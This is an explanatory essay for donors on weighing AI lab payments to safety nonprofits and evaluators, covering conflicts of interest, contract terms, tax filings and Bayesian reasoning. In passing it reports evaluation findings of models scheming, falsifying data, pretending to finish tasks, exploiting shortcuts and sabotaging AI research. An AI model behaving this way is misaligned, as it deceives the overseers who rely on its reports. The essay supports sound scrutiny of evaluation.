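# Payments from AI Labs to Safety Nonprofits: Judging Their Value as Evidence and Their Conflicts of Interest

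## Why donors look at lab payments

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

A safety nonprofit is a charity or similar body that aims to reduce risks from AI. Some of these groups test the labs' models, and others study the risks less directly. Some accept payment from labs, in money or in free use of the labs' models. A donor considering supporting such a group could take the payment as a sign that its work is useful, or as a reason to distrust what it publishes about that lab.

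### What labs pay for

Payments for testing cause the most argument. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. One reason to want one is that a lab testing its own model also wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues add that even if everyone inside the lab is honest, close-knit teams tend to censor their own doubts, and an outsider has less reason to.

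OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how this works from the buyer's side. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside groups tested early versions for traits such as deception, skill at hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work. OpenAI gave some testers versions with safeguards removed, and let some read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it with further training. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticise the method. OpenAI also asks subject experts to try models on tasks from their own field and score the help they get.

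Labs also pay nonprofits for work other than safety tests. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists its paid work on its *Support us* page. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, and later to audit the problem set's data. Google DeepMind paid it to evaluate models. Its other clients include an investment firm, the European Union's AI Office and the evaluator METR. So a nonprofit that takes lab money may also have other kinds of clients.

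Labs can also pay in kind. OpenAI offers its assessors direct payment, credits that cover the cost of running its models, or both. For a group that runs thousands of automated tests, the credits may matter as much as a fee.

### What a donor cannot see

Donors to a malaria charity can rely on trials that compare deaths among people who did and did not receive bed nets, but donors trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have no similar evidence. If no catastrophe happens, that might have been the outcome without their donations too.

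A hypothetical example shows how little donors can learn from outcomes. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of catastrophe over the next ten years from 10% to 9.9%, which would be an extraordinary achievement for one grant. The chance of no catastrophe is then 90.1%, compared with 90% if the grant does nothing. The ratio between the two is about 1.001, so a donor who sees ten years pass without a catastrophe learns almost nothing about whether the money helped.

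Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a particular group would cut extinction risk, similar to the estimates that the charity evaluator GiveWell is known for in global health. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, replied that nobody could produce such a figure with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. He thought people should make more of these estimates, but said they would be very rough, because the inputs would be guesses that readers would disagree about, and changing them would change the answer radically. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at the large funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that GiveWell relies on studies that took longer to run than most of the AI safety field has existed. Research directions in AI can go in and out of fashion within a few years.

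In *GiveWell for AI Safety*, a writer for Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, describes trying to rate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety groups. After about 20 hours, the writer had instead produced a map that sorted groups by how they hope to help. At the end, the writer had six organisations that were seeking donations and was "pretty unsure" how to rank them. The post also describes donors treating other funders' decisions as evidence, since they worry that if the big funders passed on a project, there must be something wrong with it.

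Policy work is no easier to evaluate. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (2026) lists familiar obstacles, including results that take years and several groups working on one issue with no clear way to divide the credit. It still argues that proxy indicators (measurable things that tend to go along with impact) are good enough to be worth collecting.

One plausible proxy is whether people outside the nonprofit have given something up to use its work. A researcher at FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, applied this idea to 18 funding proposals in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026). Each forecast was about whether a named outsider would give something up to take a publicly documented action that relied on the project's work. Passing citations and social media attention did not count. For Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting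 AI models, the test was whether two frontier labs or government safety institutes would document using its tools in an official evaluation. The forecast chance of this happening by the end of 2028 was 21% with no grant and 31% if a donor met the full request of $1.96 million.

Those numbers come from automated web research by the vendor's own product, so they deserve little weight. The researcher's reason for measuring uptake is more interesting: uptake is admittedly not the same as impact, but impact is very hard to measure. A lab's payment is a form of uptake in which the lab also spends money, so it looks to a donor like a better clue to impact than most.

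### Two ways to read a payment

A lab's payment to a safety nonprofit can be read favourably because the lab is an unusually well-informed buyer. It knows more about its own models than any grantmaker does, employs people who could run many of the tests themselves, and has plenty of other uses for the money. If it still hires an outside group, and does so again the next year, then people with good information have judged that the group supplies something the lab lacks.

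On this view, grants are a weaker check on an organisation's value than lab payments. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, an essay from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, argues that organisations can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers of a thesis, without proving their value to anyone who would use the work. Some evidence suggests that labs do use what they commission. OpenAI says that outside reviewers of its gpt-oss experiment led it to change its procedure, and it published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This is the buyer's own account, but OpenAI probably would not have gone to this trouble if the review were only for show.

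The weak point in this argument is the step from "the lab wants it" to "it makes the world safer". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, treats this step as the crux in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), his defence of safety businesses. Selling is good discipline if the incentives customers create are close enough to the incentive to reduce extreme risks. Otherwise it pulls an organisation towards less useful work. He thinks the two are close in a few areas, such as software that monitors AI agents, but admits that nobody has yet verified this in practice. BlueDot, despite its enthusiasm, opens by conceding that markets are "terrible at pricing safety".

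Lab payments can bias an evaluation without anyone lying. An evaluator makes dozens of small choices, such as which tests to run, how long to keep probing, how to word an ambiguous result, and whether to fight over a deleted paragraph. If the lab being judged also decides whether there will be another contract, the evaluator has a reason to make each choice in the lab's favour, and can do so every time while sincerely believing that the report is fair. Hobbhahn has the same worry about people who, like him, build safety businesses. He calls motivated reasoning a core danger for them, because almost every decision that trades safety for profit comes with some argument that it will be better in the long run.

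*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, goes further. It argues that because the labs decide who gets access to their models, when, and under what confidentiality terms, evaluators are in effect the labs' subordinates and end up helping with their public relations. The author reports that insiders have said they cannot criticise the labs in public for fear of losing access. ControlAI campaigns for a very different strategy, and commenters disputed parts of the essay. One replied that lawmakers find it easier to require outside testing when competent testers already exist. Another objected to inferring bias from job histories and friendships, because expertise is scarce and financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee.

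The point about access survives those objections, I would say, if one looks at how evaluators themselves behave.

METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several labs, that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between them. METR stands by its conclusions. It takes no money from labs, so any pressure it felt came from needing their cooperation.

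Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from AI labs. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens (the units in which labs meter use of their models). Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, and refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. Apollo Research (2026) has since announced that it is changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and gave growing market demand as one reason.

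When a safety nonprofit refuses lab payments, donors have to make up the difference. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR, which she founded, competes with labs for staff as lab salaries rise sharply, so the money it can raise limits its hiring.

### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest is a stake that could sway an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does, so saying that an evaluator has one is not an accusation. The conflict remains even if a particular report is accurate, and pointing it out does not prove a report wrong.

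Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and they have the most developed vocabulary for this conflict. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024), from the US body that oversees audit firms, treats freedom from conflicts of interest as part of objectivity, alongside impartiality and intellectual honesty. TXCPA's *A Refresher on Auditor Independence* (2026), written for accountants in Texas, gives the standard definitions of two kinds of independence. Independence in fact is the auditor's objectivity and impartiality while doing the work. Independence in appearance means avoiding situations that a reasonable third party who knew all the relevant facts would see as impairing that objectivity.

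The test of appearance is stricter than it sounds, and also fairer, because it depends on how an arrangement looks to someone who knows the relevant facts. Suppose a lab pays an evaluator a fixed fee in advance and has no say over what the evaluator publishes. The fee might look bad in a headline, but an informed outsider might reasonably be satisfied. Now suppose the evaluator takes no fee, but its director is privately negotiating for a job at the lab. That arrangement fails the test, even though it looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about the negotiations.

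Donors cannot observe whether a nonprofit's judgment is actually independent, but they can check whether it appears to be, which is why regulators require both actual and apparent independence. The SEC, the US securities regulator, reasons that investors will have less confidence in even a good audit if they do not perceive the auditor as independent. Something similar may already have happened in AI policy. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that a conflict of interest involving Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company, led to a considerable loss of political support, even though the people concerned eventually remedied it.

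### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion over lab payments comes from failing to separate whether the lab values the work, whether the work reduces risk, and whether an outsider can trust the findings.

Whether labs will pay for work and whether it reduces risk are separate questions. Hobbhahn imagines a group that sells safety evaluations to labs and finds that the same customers will pay more for capability tests and environments for training models. The labs would value that work highly, but it might do nothing for safety. He also thinks that most theoretical research and most AI governance work has no clear business case, so when labs don't pay for it, that is very little evidence about whether it reduces risk.

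Even accurate findings don't reduce risk if nobody acts on them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that no outside evaluation has ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model's release. But Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Knowing who paid the testers would not settle whether testing reduces risk.

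A payment is mainly evidence that the lab values the work. It is evidence that the work reduces risk only to the extent that what the lab wants to buy also makes its models safer. It is also a reason to trust the evaluator less, and how much less depends on the terms. A donor who learns of a large contract can therefore be right both to think the group is more useful and to read its next report on that lab with more suspicion.

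## Finding out what was paid and on what terms

"Lab funding" covers arrangements with very different terms. A lab might pay an invoice for six weeks of testing, or give API credits instead of money. Some of its engineers might donate their own savings without the lab's involvement. The type of arrangement determines who could stop the funding and where a donor might find a record of it.

### The channels

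The entries below describe typical arrangements, and a particular contract can differ.

| Channel | What changes hands | Who decides | Who can end it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-rate fee | Cash for a defined piece of work, at a commercial consultant's price | The lab picks the evaluator, which can refuse | Either side; the lab need only not renew | Often that the work happened, rarely the sum |
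| Cost recovery | Cash that covers the evaluator's costs and no more | As for a market-rate fee | As for a market-rate fee | The same, and nobody outside can check the costs |
| Free model use | Tokens, API credits or access to unreleased models | The lab | The lab, often at short notice | Only what either side mentions, seldom in dollars |
| Research grant | Cash for a project, usually one the nonprofit proposed | The lab's grant staff | The lab, when the grant runs out | Usually an announcement |
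| Lab-backed fund | Cash from a pool that labs fill wholly or partly | The fund's staff or reviewers | The fund, for one grantee; the labs, for the whole pool | Usually a published list of grants |
| Company-linked foundation | Cash from a charity whose wealth or board is tied to a lab | The foundation's board | The board | In the US, grants on the foundation's own tax return |
| Gifts from lab employees | Personal money or shares | Each donor | Each donor | Almost nothing, unless the nonprofit adds them up |

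A market-rate fee and one that only covers costs can look the same from outside, but the nonprofit has more to lose from the market-rate fee if the lab leaves. Suppose a test costs the nonprofit $200,000 in staff time, computing and overheads, and a consultancy would charge $300,000 for it. If the nonprofit charges $300,000, it earns $100,000 that it can spend on other research, and it loses that money if the lab goes elsewhere next year. If it charges $200,000, it only breaks even, so it has less to lose. If it charges $150,000, its donors cover part of the lab's bill. Epoch AI's *Funders* page says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its partners, and puts any profit back into its mission. This policy protects donors' money, but any profit also gives Epoch AI more reason to keep each client.

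To judge free model use, a reader needs to know what the tokens are for. If an evaluator is testing an unreleased model, free access is close to unavoidable because the model isn't on sale and has no list price. METR uses its free tokens for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, and Barnes has written that several labs keep its access open even when it isn't conducting a specific evaluation. This broader access looks more like a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens or do less.

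Lab-backed funds, such as the AI Safety Fund, and company-linked foundations, such as the OpenAI Foundation, put another decision-maker between the lab and the nonprofit. When employees donate, the lab makes no decision, but METR still refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Under an earlier policy that Barnes described, METR was open to such donations, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they stayed below half of its funding.

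A group's job title is a poor guide to whether or how it is paid. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced four "embedded assessors", outside groups whose staff work inside the lab for a while: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Transluce has the same title but is taking no fee.

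### System cards

A system card, the report a lab publishes with a model, usually names the outside groups that tested the model and summarises their findings. It is the quickest way to learn that a lab has a relationship with a group. But the lab writes the card and seldom has a reason to discuss money in it.

In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, OpenAI said that it agrees on excerpts with its evaluators but has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Asked whether it had commissioned tests from organisations with no financial or governance ties to it, OpenAI said yes and named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and British government institutes. It added that "in some instances" it had paid private consultants, but did not identify them. A reader can rule out METR, which takes no company money,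 but would have to look elsewhere to find out whether Apollo Research or Pattern Labs was paid. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, preferred not to name its evaluators.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside groups, or a little over two per card. The same outside groups appear in different developers' cards, which fits the short list of specialised private evaluators that Brundage and colleagues give. In some cases a developer funds a group that helps evaluate it.

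The study also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds these evaluations. The funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

These findings depend on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose, as the researchers acknowledge. Undisclosed lab payments could only raise the number of developer-funded evaluators, so the reported number is a minimum. The concentration result could be wrong in either direction. If nonprofits publish only their large donations, for example, their funding will look more concentrated than it is. The 68% figure has a different weakness, because it counts a single benchmark run the same as a month of investigation. It therefore doesn't show that outsiders did about a third of the work.

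### The evaluators' own reports

Evaluators' own reports usually don't give payment terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by labs and some by outside groups, from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they covered each of nine topics. The topic it calls integrity, which covers how the auditor was selected and compensated, averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine. Only 3 reports gave any details of auditor selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those mostly described the contracts of people hired to attempt the same tasks as the model for comparison.

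A report's silence about payment is not a sign that money changed hands. All three METR reports in the sample scored zero on integrity, even though METR could simply have said that it was not paid. Staufer and colleagues scored disclosure, not how well the tests were run.

Some evaluators have since promised to disclose more. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, commits the nonprofit to state clearly when a lab has paid for an evaluation and to require the lab to do the same. Transluce also promises to mention free compute credits in any research that used them. It had carried out no paid evaluations at the time of that update. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to be open about the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work.

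### What OpenAI's contracts allow

Reports may contain so little about money partly because contracts forbid disclosing it. When OpenAI described its external testing in November 2025, it attached excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The excerpts are illustrative and their wording varies, so any one evaluator's contract may differ. They are still worth reading closely because outsiders rarely see such terms.

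OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Under that rule, OpenAI cannot cut a fee because it dislikes a finding, but it can still choose not to hire the assessor again. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is a little broader. It rules out "any form of payment or other reward" contingent on findings, which seems to cover the promise of a follow-up contract.

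OpenAI's published terms let an evaluator use its work for research, academic, scientific or educational purposes if the use is not commercial, so the evaluator cannot sell its findings to another client. The evaluator also may not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and must submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before publishing. OpenAI describes this review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the review to those purposes or set a deadline. OpenAI could therefore withhold approval for other reasons or take a long time to answer. It does approve some reports, and points to those by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review. Outsiders cannot count the reports that OpenAI delayed or that evaluators never submitted.

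**Unreleased models.** Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and each version or snapshot counts separately. Evaluators often test early snapshots, so their results can stay confidential even if OpenAI later releases a slightly different version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who independently rerun their tests on the public model can publish without its approval.

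The definition of confidential information also includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". This clause matters most to a donor because it lets OpenAI stop an evaluator from revealing its fee. A nonprofit that won't give a figure may therefore be keeping a promise rather than dodging the question, and the donor can ask it to request OpenAI's permission to share the figure. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, so questions about older work may get fuller answers.

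Evaluators were more open about their terms a year later. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes the terms of a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and temporary workspace. In the table's terms, this is free model use plus some costs in kind.

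Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access they request. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

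Apollo Research has sent a team of six to OpenAI for four months on similar terms. According to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions in public "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

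That right is an improvement on a contract with secret terms. A donor reading Apollo's final reports should be able to tell where OpenAI withheld something, even if not what it was. Both announcements come from groups with an interest in the pilots looking credible, so the test will be whether the right is used in the final reports.

### Funding pages

Some nonprofits list their income on their websites. Epoch AI's page is a good model, with separate lists for donations and paid work.

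Epoch AI's donations list covers gifts of $70,000 or more, nearly all with a month and an exact sum. The entries for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022. The list of paid work gives the client, the project and the year, but no sums, and Epoch AI may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. As of late 2026, the list has 17 entries for 13 clients. Eight are for frontier labs: three each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one each for xAI and Anthropic.

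Naming the projects is useful because a joint report with Google DeepMind raises different questions from a paid evaluation of Google DeepMind's models, and the list includes both. The list also shows that OpenAI commissioned three projects related to FrontierMath, whose funding caused a public dispute in early 2025.

Epoch AI's list also includes work that other sources miss. It has model evaluations for xAI in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. Both can be true, since Epoch AI may have tested something else or at another time, but a reader who relied only on the survey might conclude that xAI was not buying evaluations from anyone.

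The page doesn't show how much of Epoch AI's income comes from labs. The eight lab entries, out of 17, could account for a tenth of its contract income or nine tenths. A donor could most easily find out by asking for the total received from all frontier labs last year. A nonprofit with several lab clients could often give that number without revealing the price of any single contract.

The page also discloses that Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. A list of payers would not include this financial tie.

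### Form 990

Most US charities, except very small ones, must file Form 990 with the federal tax agency, the IRS, every year, and the public can read it. The news organisation ProPublica keeps free searchable copies. The form is less informative than a good funding page, but a nonprofit can't choose whether to publish it.

The relevant section is Part VIII, the statement of revenue. Line 1 covers gifts and grants. Government grants go on line 1e, and those from companies, foundations and individuals mostly go on line 1f, with the total on line 1h. Line 2 covers program service revenue, which is money the charity earns by doing its charitable work for paying clients, with the total on line 2g. The summary on the first page repeats both totals, on lines 8 and 9, next to the previous year's.

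A payment belongs on line 2 if it buys a service for the payer's own direct needs, and on line 1 if it supports work for the public. A lab's fee for testing its model should appear on line 2, whether the nonprofit charges a consultant's rate or only covers its costs. A research grant from the same lab should appear on line 1f, combined with other gifts.

This gives a donor a quick upper limit on the fees labs paid. Suppose a nonprofit reports total revenue of $8 million and program service revenue of $400,000. Lab fees then can't exceed 5% of its revenue, even if labs were its only clients. Nonprofits often have other clients. Payments for METR's small contract to assist the European AI Office and for Epoch AI's work for an investment firm would also normally go on line 2.

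The form leaves out a good deal:

- It doesn't name the clients behind line 2. The charity labels each type of service in its own words.
- Schedule B, an attachment, lists large contributors, but most charities can remove the names and addresses from the public copy. A reader may see a gift of $3 million from nobody in particular.
- It has no place for a donor's employer, so a gift from a lab's engineer looks like a gift from a dentist.
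- It probably misses free model use. Charities leave donated services and the free use of equipment or facilities out of reported revenue, and API credits resemble those more than they resemble cash.

A donor can find some of the missing names in the funders' own tax returns. A US charity that makes grants of more than $5,000 to other organisations generally lists them in Schedule I of its return, and private foundations list theirs on Form 990-PF. This doesn't work for a grant made directly by a lab, because companies file no such form. It works badly for donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which individuals recommend grants, because the sponsor appears as the giver. Epoch AI's own page names the individuals behind several such gifts.

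Many evaluators file no Form 990, including for-profit ones and most groups based outside the United States. If a larger charity hosts a project, the host's return combines the project's finances with its own. The form also comes out late. A charity whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, or until November with an extension, so a donor giving in December 2026 probably won't have the figures for 2025.

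A single year's revenue can also mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter post based on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, though it spent $2.9 million in 2024. The post presents this as a sign that independent research is fragile, which may be right. The drop may also reflect accounting, because charities often record a grant covering several years in the year the funder promises it and show little income afterwards. Either way, a percentage of one year's revenue would be close to meaningless. If $20,000 of that $22,060 had been a lab's fee, labs would have supplied 91% of Redwood's revenue but paid for only 0.7% of its spending. Averaging over several years helps, and Schedule A of the form usually lists five years of support.

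### Adding up the lab money at Transluce

Even with full disclosure, the share of a nonprofit's revenue that is "lab money" depends on what a donor decides to count. Transluce reports that in 2025 it received no revenue from AI developers as organisations, but that 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations.

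The share of lab money is 0% if it counts only money that a lab decided to pay, and 38% if it also counts gifts from people who work at labs. The 0% figure is the relevant one for judging whether labs value Transluce's work enough to buy it, while the 38% figure is a better guide to whether Transluce might hesitate to upset people connected with a lab.

If Transluce's revenue were $10 million, $3.8 million of it would have come from lab employees. Transluce would report all $3.8 million on line 1f of its Form 990, together with its other gifts. A donor who read only that form would see no contract income and no link to any lab.

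The share could also be higher than 38%. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave, so someone who left Anthropic in March and donated in April would count as an ordinary supporter. If $1 million of the remaining $6.2 million came from former staff, including them would raise the share to 48%. Counting free credits would raise it too.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) goes much further, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that those charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among all of them. Bak-Coleman asks whether placing a charity between an evaluator and the companies it judges really removes the companies' influence, and how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. Epoch AI's donations list includes an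 example of the kind of funding Bak-Coleman describes, $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

The worry is reasonable, but counting this way soon stops being useful. Much of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from people who made fortunes in technology, so a definition wide enough to include them all would put most evaluators near 100% and couldn't help a donor choose between them. Bak-Coleman's diagrams also show who is connected to whom, not how much money moved or whether anyone used it as leverage. For most purposes, it seems sensible to count only current employees and recent leavers, and to note any large gift from a major lab investor separately.

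Counting the money linked to each company separately is often more useful than counting it all together. In 2025, OpenAI employees supplied 6% of Transluce's revenue, and employees of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, supplied 32%. If these gifts influence Transluce's reports, those from Anthropic employees could make a report on OpenAI harsher and a report on Anthropic more lenient. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose funding from the developer it is evaluating, from that developer's immediate competitors, and from the employees of either. The policy doesn't require it to disclose how many people gave the money, and a donor should ask. If one Anthropic employee gave the whole 32%, that person could remove almost a third of Transluce's income by stopping, whereas if 50 employees gave it, no one of them could do much harm.

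## Judging what a payment says about the lab's view of the work

Economists infer what people value from what they buy, using the theory of revealed preference that Paul Samuelson set out in 1938. If a shopper could have afforded pears but bought apples, the purchase shows that they prefer apples at those prices. The theory appeals to people who distrust talk because a purchase, unlike praise, costs money.

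Some people in AI safety apply the idea to nonprofits. The forum post *Don't default to nonprofit* argues that making money shouldn't be a safety group's goal but can be a useful proxy for it. The writers would rather rely on revenue than try to convince "some overworked new grad" at a large funder to estimate the group's value.

A purchase, though, shows only that the buyer thought everything it got was worth at least the price. Suppose a lab pays $300,000 for a test of a new model. The lab values findings that could change its safety decisions at $50,000, reports of ordinary bugs at $100,000, and being able to tell the public that outsiders tested the model at $200,000. Together these are worth $350,000 to the lab, so it buys the test, but it would not have paid $300,000 for the safety findings alone.

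The size of the fee is also a poor guide to how much a lab values the work, because a lab that spends billions of dollars a year gives up little to pay $300,000. The lab may find it harder to spare its engineers' time, open up an unreleased model or risk an embarrassing result, so a donor can often learn more from whether it does these things than from the fee. And the payment may not reflect the whole lab's view. The person who signs the contract may run a safety team with its own budget, and the executives who decide on releases may never read the report.

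The donor is trying to find out whether the lab *values the safety work*, meaning that it would pay for the findings to reduce risks from its models, even if paying brought it no customers, publicity or legal protection.

### Why else a lab might pay

Labs do sometimes act on what outsiders find. OpenAI and Apollo Research together built tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour consistent with scheming in several labs' models and described an early method for reducing it. OpenAI also renewed the partnership and added scheming-related categories to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. It is hard to say how much of that was due to Apollo, since OpenAI's own researchers were working on the same problem, but a lab that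 values the work would behave roughly this way.

Some safety work also improves a lab's products, because many safety problems are defects that customers would complain about. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsifies data and pretends to have finished a task. A business using the model would want that fixed whatever it thought about catastrophic risk. A commenter on Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* calls this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that making models more reliable and controllable also makes them more valuable. A lab that buys such work may sincerely value it and still have no interest in safety work without a commercial benefit.

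A lab may pay because a law or regulator expects evidence. Apollo Research (2026) has warned that evaluators without deeper access may be unable to verify safety claims, which could undermine the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a US defence act. Political promises create similar but weaker pressure. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November 2026 pilot of embedded assessments, which puts outside evaluators inside the company, as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord.

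The same pilot's history makes reputation a plausible motive. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the actual programme appears much more restrictive. A lab that mainly wanted credit would match a rival's pledge in public and then deliver less, but a lab that wanted the findings might also limit access, to protect its trade secrets. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI deserves some credit, because no one was forcing it to do anything, and that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

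**Advertising.** An alarming result can help a lab by showing that its model is capable. Leicht argues that when outsiders confirm that OpenAI's models can plan and scheme to a worrying degree, they support its claim to be on track to artificial general intelligence. Labs can amplify such results by choosing who gets access and what to feature in the system card. Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, scored almost perfectly on the tasks and beat the human baselines. A safety researcher would take this as a warning, but an investor might take it as a sign that the model is good at AI research.

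Some evidence counts against reading everything this way. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. It cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents that correction as good practice, which suggests that the company does not want only flattering numbers. METR takes no fee, so the example bears on OpenAI's attitude to evaluation in general. The playbook also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, because a cruder setup can understate what a model can do. This is a fair technical point, but the request also means that the reports show OpenAI's product working well.

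A lab may pay for safety work partly to earn goodwill with researchers, since labs hire from the same small pool of people who work at evaluators and safety nonprofits. OpenAI has said it pays outside testers because it wants the field to be well funded and sustainable. That may be entirely sincere, but the payments would also earn a lab friends, some of whom may apply for jobs there or criticise it more gently.

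### Turning a payment into a probability

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these motives against each other. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 40% is therefore odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × (P(payment if the lab values the safety work) ÷ P(payment if it does not))

The prior odds are the donor's odds before learning of the payment, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a lab with no interest in safety would have been just as likely to make the payment, the ratio is 1 and the donor learns nothing from it, however large the payment.

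Suppose the law requires an audit, and 99% of labs that value the work would buy one, as would 90% of labs that don't. The ratio is 1.1, so a donor who started at 40% confidence that the lab values the work would raise the odds from 0.67 to 0.73, which is a probability of 0.73 ÷ 1.73, or 42%. The payment is therefore very weak evidence of the lab's view. The table applies the same steps to other cases, starting from 40% in every row. All the percentages are invented.

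| What the donor learns | Chance if the lab values the safety work | Chance if it does not | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab bought an audit that the law requires | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 42% |
| The lab gave free credits once | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 47% |
| The lab chose to buy an evaluation at full price | 60% | 30% | 2 | 57% |
| It then bought another after the evaluator published criticism | 48% | 12% | 4 | 73% |
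| It also documented a change that it made in response | 24% | 3% | 8 | 84% |

Each of the last two rows builds on the row above it. In the fourth row, the donor learns that a lab bought an evaluation, received public criticism and then bought again. Of the labs that value the work, 60% make the first purchase and 80% of those buy again, which gives 48%. Of the labs that don't, 30% make the first purchase and 40% of those buy again, which gives 12%.

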